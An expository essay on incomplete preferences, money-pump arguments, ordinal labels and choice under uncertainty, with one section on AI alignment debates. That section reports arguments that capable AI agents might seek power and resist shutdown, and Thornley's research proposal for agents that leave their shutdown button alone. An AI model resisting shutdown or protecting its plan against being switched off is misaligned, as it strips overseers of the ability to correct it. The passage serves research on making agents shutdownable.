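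An academic who foresaw the whole series would stop after the first exchange, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The academic, who holds the full professorship, can first pay $20 to keep it and end the negotiations. Otherwise the dean offers the associate post and, if the academic refuses that, the assistant post. At the last step, the academic would take the assistant post. The second step is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the academic would take the associate one. So the first step is a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. The academic pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the professorship at no cost.

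Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This is true of the academic's pump but not the would-be lawyer's. A non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, because the would-be lawyer may keep the poetry she gets in exchange for L+.

Peterson's objection, though, is that prospectism permits her to lose, not that she must. A prospectist could answer that she may make either trade but not both, just as a doctor may prescribe either of two drugs but not the two together. This answer needs a rule against making both trades, and we then have to ask whether an agent who follows the rule still has gaps in their preferences.

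### Filling the gap by a vote

Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, gives a rule that keeps Hare's idea of considering every way of filling the gaps in the preferences. Three strict rankings of the careers are consistent with the preference for L+ over L. Kaivanto counts these rankings as votes, giving a career two points for each first place and one for each second.

| Ranking | L+ | P | L |
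|---|---|---|---|
| L+, P, L | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P, L+, L | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| L+, L, P | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 |

L+ wins, so the would-be lawyer keeps it and the pump never starts. Other voting rules would also work, as long as she doesn't switch between them or break ties at random. Kaivanto adds that the vote gives her a better-than-even chance of picking the career that turns out to have the higher utility.

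This solves Peterson's problem by completing the agent's preferences, at least when she chooses. Kaivanto describes the task as inferring the agent's "underlying, as-yet unknown preferences", but an agent whose preferences are really incomplete has no such preferences to discover.

The result also depends on which careers are on the list. If we replace L with a slightly worse-paid poetry career, the same count gives poetry 5 points and L+ only 3. If she counts again for each new list, she could swap L+ for poetry when the list includes the worse-paid poetry career, then swap poetry for L when the list includes a worse-paid law career. She would then have gone from L+ to L, which is the loss the vote was meant to prevent. To avoid it, she would have to fix one list for the whole series.

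### A pump that forces

Gustafsson's own argument for completeness tries to construct a forcing money pump in two stages. In the first, the agent chooses between keeping L+ and giving it up for a later choice between poetry and L. Giving up L+ and then taking L is irrational, because she ends up with less than she could have kept. Gustafsson holds that a series of choices is irrational only if it includes an irrational choice or the agent has irrational beliefs or preferences.

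The faulty choice must be the first, because by the second L+ is gone and she is picking between two careers she has no preference between. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so giving up L+ was irrational even if she would have gone on to choose poetry.

This principle of precaution protects her from the two-step pump, but following it through a longer series of choices can leave her with a loss. Suppose she holds the offer at $121,000 and faces these steps in order.

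| Step | She can take | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at $120,000 | Go to step 2 |
| 2 | Law at $119,000 | Go to step 3 |
| 3 | Poetry | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Poetry with $1,000 less a year | Keep law at $121,000 |

She has no preference at step 4, so she might take either career. At step 3, going on might leave her with the worse-paid poetry career, and it can't get her anything she prefers to poetry. By the principle of precaution, she takes poetry. Step 2 is then a choice between law at $119,000 and poetry, and again she might take either. So at step 1, going on might leave her with law at $119,000, and she prefers neither possible result to law at $120,000. By the same principle, she takes the $120,000. She has accepted a pay cut of $1,000 a year, although she could have refused every offer and kept $121,000.

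The argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need the principle of precaution, because the academic has a preference at every step and can predict each later choice. Someone with a gap in her preferences can't predict each later choice, so the argument against incomplete preferences needs an assumption about how she should treat a choice that could go either way.

Gustafsson lists six assumptions for the argument against cyclic preferences and ten for the argument for completeness. Both arguments assume that agents predict their later choices, that only what is still attainable matters to a choice, and that it is irrational to pay for what one could keep for free. The argument against cycles adds only that someone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount for it. The argument for completeness instead relies on the assumptions behind the principle of precaution. It also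 assumes that if someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, this remains true when either option is made slightly worse.

The principle is hardest to accept when she knows what she will do. Even if she is certain that she will refuse every offer and keep $121,000, the principle would still require her to take the pay cut at step 1, to protect herself from choices she knows she won't make. Gustafsson replies that the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about her beliefs, so it is no weaker when she is certain. But ignoring her beliefs seems to be the mistake, since precautions usually make sense only against things that might happen.

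Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, continuity and the usual form of independence depend on this argument because they assume completeness. His pumps for acyclicity and for a weaker form of independence don't assume it. He had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete, and that it works if they are complete but indeterminate, which is close to how Broome understands "better".

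### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a rule for agents with gaps, which is never to choose an option they prefer less than one they have already turned down. After giving up L+ for poetry, the would-be lawyer can't take L, so she keeps poetry. In the four-step series, she can refuse every offer.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes her choose against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. The rule goes against her preferences only if she also prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, she prefers A to C. Everything she could get by turning down A was worse than A, so she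 would have taken A in the first place.

The proof assumes that she can foresee her later options. If she gives up L+ for poetry and the poetry career unexpectedly falls through, she might have to choose between law at $120,000 and law at $119,000. Both are worse than L+, so the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that we can blame this kind of loss on her lack of information instead of her preferences.

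Gustafsson would object that L+ is a sunk cost once she has given it up. Two people could face the same choice between poetry and L, and the rule would allow only one of them to take L because of an offer that no longer exists. However, the usual reason for ignoring sunk costs is that attending to them leads people to choose things they prefer less. Here she uses the past only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. This defence doesn't work for the academic with cyclic preferences, because at the last step of the rearranged series he would have to keep the full professorship even though he prefers the assistant post.

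The rule leaves her preferences incomplete but narrows what she can choose. After turning down L+, she chooses poetry over L as if she preferred it. But if the firm then offers $122,000, she may accept or refuse, so she isn't treating poetry and L+ as equally good. If she refuses, she can't later accept $121,000. Each offer she refuses raises the lowest salary at which she could return to law, and after enough refusals her choices may look much like those of someone with a definite break-even point.

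### Keeping to a plan

She could instead choose among whole plans at the start. In the two-trade series, the plan that ends with L is worse than keeping L+, so she rejects it and adopts one of the others. In one version of this defence, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, she follows her plan unless she comes to prefer not to. If she plans to refuse all four offers in the longer series, she never prefers an alternative at any step.

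Gustafsson agrees that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires this approach, but he sees nothing irrational about dropping the plan at step 4. Her only reason against ending with the worse-paid poetry career was that she could have had the better-paid one, and that option is no longer available. This shows at most that she may change her mind, not that she has to. A person who reliably keeps to such plans will never suffer the loss.

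In another version of the defence, she revises her preferences when she adopts a plan, so that she now prefers L+ to poetry. Gustafsson's reply is stronger against this version, because if she has to get rid of the gaps in her preferences to avoid losing money, that counts against having them. But she can adopt a plan and follow it without filling those gaps. If she faced the same offers again next year, she could plan to write poetry instead.

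### Staying with what she has

Peterson reports that Nicolas Espinoza, in an unpublished paper, proposes stopping the money pump with a bias towards the status quo, so that an agent swaps only for an option that is equally good or better. Bewley's rule of inertia likewise keeps the would-be lawyer from giving up L+. The rule doesn't remove the gap in her preferences, because a small raise still doesn't change what she chooses.

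The disadvantage is that she can miss gains. Suppose she starts with L, can exchange it for poetry, and can then exchange poetry for L+. If she judges each offer separately, she refuses the first trade and stays with L, although the two trades would have given her L+, a career she prefers. To avoid this, she has to consider where a series of trades leads, which again requires planning.

### The exchange among AI alignment researchers

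Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have argued about the same question. According to Thornley, they cited "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. These theorems supposedly show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available one. The researchers reasoned that capable AI agents would avoid such strategies, so they would maximise expected utility and might then seek power and resist shutdown.

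Thornley checked the theorems people cited and found none showing that incomplete preferences lead to losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments for completeness aren't theorems, since they rest on substantive assumptions such as Gustafsson's.

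John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument for completeness, based on the gains an agent misses by refusing trades rather than on anyone exploiting the agent. Suppose the would-be lawyer expects one of two situations, with equal probability. In the first, she has L and can exchange it for poetry. In the second, she has poetry and can exchange it for L+. Refusing both trades gives her an even chance of L or poetry, while accepting both gives her an even chance of poetry or L+. Her chance of poetry is the same either way, but accepting replaces L with L+, so she prefers to accept both trades and should commit to doing so in advance. From then on, she acts as if she ranked L+ first, poetry second and L third.

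The trick also works when the two situations aren't equally likely. If the second is three times as likely as the first, she can use a random draw beforehand that gives a one-third chance that she will accept the trade from poetry to L+. Her overall chance of poetry stays at three quarters, and she acts on a complete ranking whatever the result of the draw. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents whose preferences have this pattern of gaps have a reason to complete them.

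This is a good objection to inertia, but an agent that plans ahead can get the same gains without it. Petersen (2023) proves a general result of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The agent in the proof first finds the plans acceptable given its current preferences. Among these, it avoids any that it previously ranked below another.

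The main conditions are as follows.

- The agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as preferred" that includes a strict preference. This is weaker than transitivity.
- The agent knows which choices and chance events may lie ahead, and has exact probabilities for them.
- If it plans afresh at each step without predicting its own later choices, the probability of an event must not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. If it does predict them, it can do without this condition.

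Gustafsson's four-step pump doesn't contradict the result, because it works only on agents who follow his principle of precaution.

An invulnerable agent might still come to act as if its preferences were complete, an effect alignment researchers call trammelling. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices are coming, and compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

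If the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, its past choices can force it to pick one of two incomparable options. Petersen proves a limit on this for series of choices without chance events. The proof assumes that the agent's options fall into groups, and that it can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups. At least as many options then stay open as there are groups. The limit doesn't apply to our would-be lawyer, who can't compare L with poetry but can compare each of them with a law career that pays far more.

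In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that an agent choosing from L+, L and poetry might take poetry once and L+ the next time, which a strict ranking can't explain. The agent isn't indifferent between them either, since a small raise wouldn't determine its choice.

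Petersen seems right that the agent's preferences stay incomplete, because a ranking should also cover what the agent would do on other occasions. But Wentworth was asking about safety, where a single occasion can matter a lot. An agent that happens to pick a plan in which nobody switches it off, and then protects that plan, is dangerous even if it could have picked another. Petersen agreed that being free to choose a plan at the start isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and had not yet worked out how the rule would combine with the other conditions meant to ensure that it does.

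### AI agents with deliberate gaps

Those conditions belong to a proposal by Thornley for AI agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent that prefers some long trajectory (a complete course of events up to shutdown) to a shorter one has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley therefore wants agents to have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, and ordinary preferences between those of the same length. Indifference between lengths wouldn't work, because indifference is transitive. If an agent were indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one with five coins, and also between the short one and a long one with six, it would be indifferent between five coins and six, and have no reason to do its job. With gaps, according to Petersen, the agent shouldn't mind shifts in probability between different shutdown times, so it has no reason to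 interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley and several colleagues reported an early test in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, with a reward that shrank when an agent kept choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively at each length. Training can therefore produce the intended pattern of choices, but these agents were too simple to show whether a capable one would leave its shutdown button alone.

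## What labels such as good and outstanding can and cannot say

Someone who can't name the salary at which law would be exactly as good as poetry may still easily call both careers outstanding. Using such labels requires much less of her than assigning exact utilities, so they might give an agent with gaps in her preferences a basis for choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who write about incommensurable values have paid less attention to scales that rank options without measuring how far apart they are than to cases where the options can't even be ranked.

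### From outcomes to labels

A labelling gives each outcome one of four levels, which from lowest to highest are poor, fair, good and outstanding. The only requirement is that if x is at least as good as y, x's label is at least as high as y's. A worse outcome therefore never gets a higher label than a better one. Equally good outcomes always share a label, but outcomes that aren't equally good can share one too.

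Ordinary words seem to follow the same rule. Dorr and colleagues hold that if x is good and y is at least as good as x, then y is good too, and they say the same of "very good" and "extremely good". They explain an apparent exception, in which a $6 coffee is expensive but a $7 sandwich isn't, by saying that "expensive" means expensive for a coffee in one case and for a sandwich in the other. A labelling therefore needs one standard for all outcomes. If we label some jobs by whether they are good for a first job and others by whether they are good for a whole career, the worse of two jobs could get the higher label.

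The condition also conflicts with some views about "better than". A few philosophers use long series of small changes to argue that the relation isn't transitive. Nebel (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the transitivity of better than*, applies the same reasoning to experiences that mix good with bad, and finds it implies that some good outcome is worse than one that isn't good. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can't use "good" as a label in our sense.

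If an outcome x has a higher label than an outcome y, then y isn't at least as good as x, because otherwise y's label would be at least as high. So x must be better than y if all outcomes are comparable. If some aren't, x and y may instead be incomparable.

### Good in itself or only the best available

A rank shows only how an outcome compares with others. The top-ranked of three job offers may still be awful, which a label of "poor" would show. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) makes this point about preference relations in general. The best available choice is sometimes harmful and the worst sometimes desirable, but an ordering of the options can't show this. The paper therefore uses bipolar scales, in which a neutral point separates the positive levels from the negative ones.

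Exact utilities don't supply a neutral point either, because the zero of an interval scale is arbitrary. A utility of 0.75 for Bangkok places it between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but the traveller might dread all three trips. Labels can include an absolute judgement that utilities leave out, so they are more than less precise utilities.

Perhaps we could recover that judgement by defining "good" in terms of "better". Earlier attempts ruled out some reasonable theories of value by definition. The philosopher Erik Carlson proposed definitions meant to avoid this problem, but Gustafsson (2016) argues against them in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*. If no such definition works, we have to add labels to the ranking as extra information.

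Dubois and colleagues also study how to choose when we can rank pros and cons only by importance. Under their simplest rule, one option is at least as good as another if its most important pro is at least as important as the other's and its most important con is no more important. In their example, Lucy can stay at home or spend part of the summer at her brother's magnificent estate on the Riviera, where she would have to put up with a mildly annoying sister-in-law. Staying at home has no pros or cons. The estate has a more important pro but also a more important con, so the rule can't rank the two options.

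Dubois and colleagues find this result counterintuitive, and their other rules put pros and cons on one scale of importance, so a strong pro can outweigh a weak con. Some apparent incomparability may therefore come from refusing to weigh pros against cons. But Walasek and Brown say people lack something close to such a shared scale when they compare research with teaching.

Some options may not fit any label. According to *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments*, two options that we can't rank may still both be positive or both be negative. But an option that combines a good feature with a bad one may not be positive, negative or even roughly neutral overall. Our definition gives every outcome a level, so it assumes that there are no such options.

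### Welfare levels in place of utilities

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) uses levels instead of numbers to study how we should weigh different people's interests. In the usual framework, which Sen developed, each person has a utility function, and a rule ranks outcomes by everyone's utilities. Since the numbers are partly arbitrary, theorists require the ranking to stay the same when other numbers with the same information replace them. If well-being has only an order, the ranking must stay the same under every change to the numbers that preserves that order.

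Nebel objects that the requirement confuses two things. Doubling everyone's utilities might describe a world in which everyone is better off, or the same world measured in smaller units. Nebel's rules therefore apply directly to levels of well-being, and any change of level is a real change in someone's life.

One of these rules sets a threshold at one level, say "fair", and ranks the outcome with more people above it as better. If the two outcomes tie, the better one is the one whose worst-off person is at a higher level. If the worst-off people are also at the same level, the rule compares the second-worst-off, and so on. The table applies the rule to three people, first at their original levels and then with everyone one level higher, which requires a fifth level, "exceptional", above "outstanding".

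| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | More people above fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | Poor, good, good | Fair, fair, outstanding | Outcome 1 (2 against 1) |
| One level higher | Fair, outstanding, outstanding | Good, good, exceptional | Outcome 2 (3 against 2) |

The usual requirement forbids this reversal, because the order of the levels is the same in both rows. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that this requirement and three other conditions together allow only rules that give absolute priority to the worst-off or the best-off person affected. Nebel replies that counting the people above a level requires only that the levels be ordered. The Mohs scale of hardness is ordinal, for example, and a collector who accepts only minerals above a certain level on it isn't treating it as more than ordinal.

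Renaming the labels should make no difference, but moving an outcome from good to outstanding may make one. Nebel's levels have no top or bottom, so everyone can move up one level. But on a scale with exactly four labels, the only way to map the levels onto each other while keeping their order is to leave each where it is. Nebel concedes that theories without special levels are simpler and, other things being equal, preferable.

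### Why labels cannot be averaged

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain good outcome and an even chance of an outstanding or a fair one. We might try to decide by giving each label a number and averaging.

| Numbers for poor, fair, good, outstanding | Good for certain | Even chance of outstanding or fair | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 3 | 6 | The gamble |
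| 1, 2, 3.5, 4 | 3.5 | 3 | The sure outcome |

All three codings put the labels in the right order. The gamble has the higher average exactly when the step from good to outstanding is bigger than the step from fair to good, and an ordinal scale doesn't record the size of the steps.

Different people can attach different utilities to the same labels. Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, imagines students who all prefer an "excellent" grade to a "good" one and a "good" one to an "average" one. A student who needs at least "good" to stay in the programme might have utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0. Another, who is applying somewhere that accepts only top grades, might have 1, 0.01 and 0. Suppose a safe project guarantees "good" and a risky one gives an even chance of "excellent" or "average". The risky project has an expected utility of 0.5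 for both students, so the first should choose the safe project and the second should choose the risky one.

We could simply declare one coding correct. Nebel calls a similar rule "grotesque". Under that rule, we choose a utility function for each person's purely ordinal levels and add up the results, which makes no more sense than ranking objects by adding their mass in grams to their height in inches.

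Even an agent with exact utilities couldn't find a coding that always works, because each label covers a range. Suppose fair covers utilities from 25 to 49, good from 50 to 79, and outstanding from 80 to 100. In one choice, the sure outcome is worth 52 and the gamble gives an equal chance of 48 or 99, for an average of 73.5. In another, the sure outcome is worth 78 and the gamble gives an equal chance of 26 or 81, for an average of 53.5. The agent should gamble in the first case but not in the second. But both choices have the same labels, so any coding gives the same answer to both.

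### Whether labels remove incomparability

If law and poetry are both outstanding, they share a level without being equally good. Law with a raise can also be outstanding and better than law without one, but it doesn't follow that it is better than poetry. Hsieh (2005), in *Equality, Clumpiness and Incomparability*, makes the related proposal that the values behind our comparisons can be "clumpy" and sort items into classes. Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, objects that an agent who treats items as belonging to one clump can lose money through a series of trades. Steglich-Petersen (2012), in *Clumps and Pumps*, replies that Peterson's argument doesn't establish this.

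Labels have another problem, which follows from their definition. It takes a different form depending on whether two incomparable outcomes may have different labels.

Suppose first that incomparable outcomes must share a label. Law (L) and the better-paid law career (L+) are both incomparable with poetry, so all three share a label. If some poetry career is incomparable with both L+ and a law career that pays slightly more, those careers must have that label too. Sharing a label is transitive, even though incomparability isn't, so the label extends to increasingly well-paid law careers for as long as we can find suitable poetry careers.

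Under the would-be lawyer's two utility functions, poetry with scores of 3 for pay and 8 for fulfilment is incomparable with law at any pay score between 6⅓ and 10.5. A more fulfilling poetry career, with scores of 3 and 12, is incomparable with law at any pay score between 9 and 16.5. Because these ranges overlap and incomparable options must share a label, law with a pay score of 16 must have the same label as law with a pay score of 6.5, although she greatly prefers the first. With enough such steps, a badly paid law career and an extremely well paid one get the same label, which then can't help her choose between them.

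Now suppose that incomparable outcomes may have different labels. If some law careers are good and others are outstanding, then at some salary a $1,000 raise moves law from good to outstanding. Consider a poetry career that is incomparable with law both before and after that raise. If the poetry career is outstanding, its label is higher than law's before the raise. If it is good or lower, law's label is higher after the raise. Either way, the labels rank a pair of careers that her preferences don't rank.

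For example, she could call a career outstanding if the lower of its scores on her two utility functions is at least 5.2, and good if that lower score is at least 4 but below 5.2. These labels meet the definition, because a career that scores at least as high as another on both functions also has at least as high a lower score. Law scores 6.0 and 5.0, and poetry 5.0 and 6.0, so both are good. A small raise that lifts law's scores to 6.3 and 5.2 makes it outstanding. If she chooses by label, she will then choose law, although her preferences still don't rank the two careers.

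Dorr and colleagues' argument against gaps has the same structure, but adds the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. If the principle applied to every label, an outcome with a higher label would always be better than one with a lower label. Someone who believes in gaps can reject the principle and keep the labels, but then an outstanding career isn't necessarily better than a merely good one, and she needs some other reason to choose the outstanding one.

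### Vague boundaries and mistaken labels

A believer in gaps could reply that the boundaries between labels are vague, so no single raise takes law from definitely good to definitely outstanding. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou uses vague labels in this way to deal with series of choices. According to Thoma's *Preferences* (2024), Andreou thinks a rational agent should avoid ending up in an unnecessarily low category, even if that means acting against a preference along the way.

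Andreou's main case is the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who receives money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony. No single step takes him from an outcome that is clearly good to one that is clearly in a worse category, so he cannot use the labels to decide which step to refuse. He can still use them to rule out finishing in agony when he could have stopped at a good outcome.

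Vague labels could likewise help the would-be lawyer choose between poetry and a law career that pays vastly more, without making any one raise decisive. But this is of little use to her, because her preferences already behave that way, with a large enough raise settling the choice even though a small one doesn't.

Thoma doubts that labels are needed even for the self-torturer. A rule based on preferences alone can exclude any option that another option "covers". Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to anything she likes less than B. The academic from the last section has cyclic preferences and pays a dean $60 to end up with his original professorship. Keeping the professorship for free covers that result, so the rule excludes it. A rule based on labels might allow it, since all the posts could be good with or without the $60.

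People can also mislabel options, for example by putting one in a higher category than another that is at least as good in every respect and better in one. This violates our definition of a labelling, but it is an easy mistake to make. Thoma thinks that rationality then requires people to follow their attitudes to particular features, such as pay and fulfilment, which labels and preferences only summarise. If so, calling law outstanding gives the would-be lawyer no new reason to choose it, because she has already considered the pay and fulfilment on which the label is based.

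### Comparing by label first

One possible repair is to rank outcomes by label first, and then only by dominance within each label. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If law, law with a raise and poetry are all labelled outstanding, law with a raise ranks above law, and poetry remains unranked against both.

This rule is transitive and never reverses a preference, since an outcome she prefers can't have a lower label. But it leaves out some of her preferences between outcomes with the same label. At a pay score of 11, both of her utility functions rank law above poetry, but poetry is more fulfilling, so law doesn't dominate it. We can fix this by using her set of utility functions instead of dominance to compare outcomes with the same label. The rule then keeps all of her preferences and also ranks incomparable outcomes that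 have different labels.

These added verdicts can be erratic. In the example with a boundary at 5.2, she starts with a gap between law and poetry, and after a small raise law ranks above poetry. If poetry's fulfilment score then rises from 8 to 8.5, its utilities become 5.2 and 6.3, so poetry is now outstanding too and the gap returns.

We might instead rank options by their labels only when the labels are at least two levels apart, so that outstanding beats fair but does not beat good. This rule has the same difficulty. If poetry is fair and a small raise takes law from good to outstanding, the labels go from one level apart to two, and the small raise is enough to rank law above poetry.

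Adding more labels makes each boundary matter less but creates more boundaries. At the extreme, she could have a separate label for every possible minimum score on her two functions. The rule would then rank any two careers with different minimums, filling nearly all the gaps in her preferences, and she would in effect be choosing by the lowest utility in her set. The repair seems most reasonable with a few broad labels based on something she has independent reason to care about, such as whether a career would support her family. But if she does care about that, it should already count in her preferences.

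### Decisions that need only an order

If each option is certain to lead to a particular outcome and the agent can rank all the outcomes, she can choose the best option without utilities. She also needs only a ranking to apply dominance, because a dominating option has the higher average however the outcomes are numbered, as long as the numbers preserve their order. If she knows only the labels, she can't use either method to separate two options whose outcomes are all labelled "good".

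The same is true of many games. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a pure-strategy equilibrium nobody randomises, so we can check for one knowing only how each player ranks the outcomes. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* states its theorems on when such equilibria exist in terms of preference relations alone. *Ordinal Games* studies players whose rankings need not be representable by a utility function, so a player could be like the agent who puts any increase in the chance of survival ahead of a dollar.

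If the players have complete preferences, every pure-strategy equilibrium remains an equilibrium when we replace outcomes with labels. A change of strategy that doesn't improve a player's outcome can't lead to a higher label. But labels can create false equilibria, because a player might want to switch from one good outcome to a better one with the same label.

Analysing mixed strategies, in which players randomise, requires more than a ranking of outcomes. In the following game, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's outcome first.

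| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Outstanding, fair | Fair, good |
| Bottom | Fair, good | Good, fair |

There is no pure-strategy equilibrium, because in every cell one player would rather switch. In the mixed equilibrium, Column plays Left with a probability q that makes Row indifferent between Top and Bottom:

q × u(outstanding) + (1 − q) × u(fair) = q × u(fair) + (1 − q) × u(good).

Solving for q gives

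q = [u(good) − u(fair)] / [u(outstanding) + u(good) − 2u(fair)].

Row must also make Column indifferent, and does so by playing Top half the time, whatever the coding.

| Numbers for poor, fair, good, outstanding | Column plays Left | Row's chance of outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 1, 2, 3.5, 4 | 3/7 | 3/14 |

The more Row values an outstanding outcome, the less often Column plays Left, and the less likely Row is to get it. Someone who knew only the labels couldn't calculate how Column should play.

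Small errors in the utilities can greatly change the outcome of a game. Conitzer describes a game with three strategies for each player and an equilibrium worth 8.5 to one and 9 to the other. Raising four of the first player's utilities by 0.1 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but the only equilibrium is then worth 7 to each. If the players have different versions in mind, both may end up with 0.

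One response is to give up numerical probabilities as well. *Equilibria in Ordinal Games* defines mixed strategies using degrees of possibility instead, and proves that every ordinal game has an equilibrium in these strategies.

Conitzer keeps the probabilities but looks for equilibria that hold under every coding. These become possible if the players meet repeatedly and can punish deviations. In our game, they could alternate between Top with Left and Top with Right, which gives Row an outstanding outcome half the time and a fair one otherwise. If Row deviates, Column plays Left or Right at random with equal probability. Row can then get outstanding and fair equally often, or good and fair equally often, and neither is better than the agreement. Column gets good and fair equally often under the agreement, and would get the same if Row punished a deviation by randomising evenly. So if only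 long-run frequencies matter, neither player gains by deviating, however we code the labels. This doesn't always work, though. Conitzer proves that no equilibrium holds under every coding in another two-by-two game, where each player gives the four outcomes four different ranks.

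## Choosing with ordinal labels and numerical probabilities

An agent who can't average labels may still know how likely each one is. Suppose a patient must choose one of three treatments, and trials have established the chance of each result.

| Treatment | Poor | Fair | Good | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% |

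The patient ranks the four results and cares about nothing else, so any two good results are equally good to her. This avoids the problem that incomparable outcomes cause for labels, but leaves open how to choose a gamble when nobody knows how far apart the levels are.

### What each rule recommends

The next table gives each treatment's chance of reaching each level, along with its 20th-percentile and median results. If 100 typical patients given a treatment were lined up from worst result to best, the 20th-percentile result would be the twentieth patient's and the median would be the fiftieth's.

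| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least fair | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of at least good | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of outstanding | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| 20th-percentile result | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Median result | Good | Outstanding | Fair |

Treatment A stochastically dominates C because A is more likely to reach at least fair, more likely to reach at least good, and equally likely to reach outstanding. The patient can therefore rule out C. Dominance can't rank A against B, because A is more likely to reach at least fair and at least good, but only B can reach outstanding.

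The other rules do not all rank A and B the same way. B is better by the median, because its fiftieth patient has an outstanding result. A is better by the 20th percentile, which is fair for A and poor for B, and by the chance of at least a good result, which is 70% for A and 60% for B.

The expected utility ranking again depends on how we number the labels. These two codings keep the labels in order but rank A and B differently.

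| Numbers for poor, fair, good, outstanding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
| 0, 2, 3, 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.055 | 2.1 |

With u for the number attached to each label, A's average exceeds B's by

0.2[u(fair) − u(poor)] + 0.1[u(good) − u(fair)] − 0.55[u(outstanding) − u(good)].

The weights are the differences between the treatments' chances of reaching each level. Treatment A therefore ranks higher only if the step from good to outstanding is small enough compared with the other two steps.

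### Manski's two rules

In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (1986) studied two rules that don't require the sizes of the steps between outcomes. Under the quantile rule, the agent fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and judges each gamble by its α-quantile, the lowest level t such that the chance of t or worse is at least α. The median is the 0.5-quantile. Under the threshold rule, the agent fixes a level and maximises the chance of getting something above it. For example, an agent who sets the level at "fair" maximises the chance of at least a good result. Manski calls this rule the utility mass model and traces it back at least to Harald Cramér in 1930.

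Neither rule depends on which numbers we assign to the labels, as long as they keep the same order. If a gamble's α-quantile is t before an order-preserving relabelling m, it is m(t) afterwards, because the same results lie below it. For example, changing "outstanding" from 3 to 3.1 changes the number attached to B's median but leaves it above A's. The chance of passing a threshold also stays the same if we relabel the threshold along with the results.

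Both rules are also compatible with stochastic dominance, at least in the weak sense that they never rank a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) points out that one gamble dominates another exactly when it is at least as good at every quantile. Treatment A meets this condition against C, but it is better than B at some quantiles and worse at others. Someone who requires all quantiles to agree therefore can't rank A and B, much as an agent can't rank two options when her utility functions disagree, but she can rank them if she chooses a single quantile to compare.

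### Quantiles and thresholds as attitudes to risk

The next table shows which treatment the patient would choose at each quantile.

| Quantile | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Poor | Poor | Tie |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | Fair | Poor | A |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | Good | Fair | A |
| Above 40%, up to 45% | Good | Good | Tie |
| Above 45% | Good | Outstanding | B |

A cautious patient uses a low quantile, and so focuses on how badly things might go. Manski makes this precise with a definition of risk that needs only a ranking of outcomes. For any outcome, compare two gambles' chances of giving that outcome or worse. The riskier gamble's chance is at least as high for every outcome below some threshold, and at most as high for every outcome from the threshold up. Treatment B is riskier than A in this sense. It has a 30% chance of a poor result, compared with 10% for A, and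 a 40% chance of a fair result or worse, compared with 30% for A. But it has a 45% chance of a good result or worse, compared with 100% for A.

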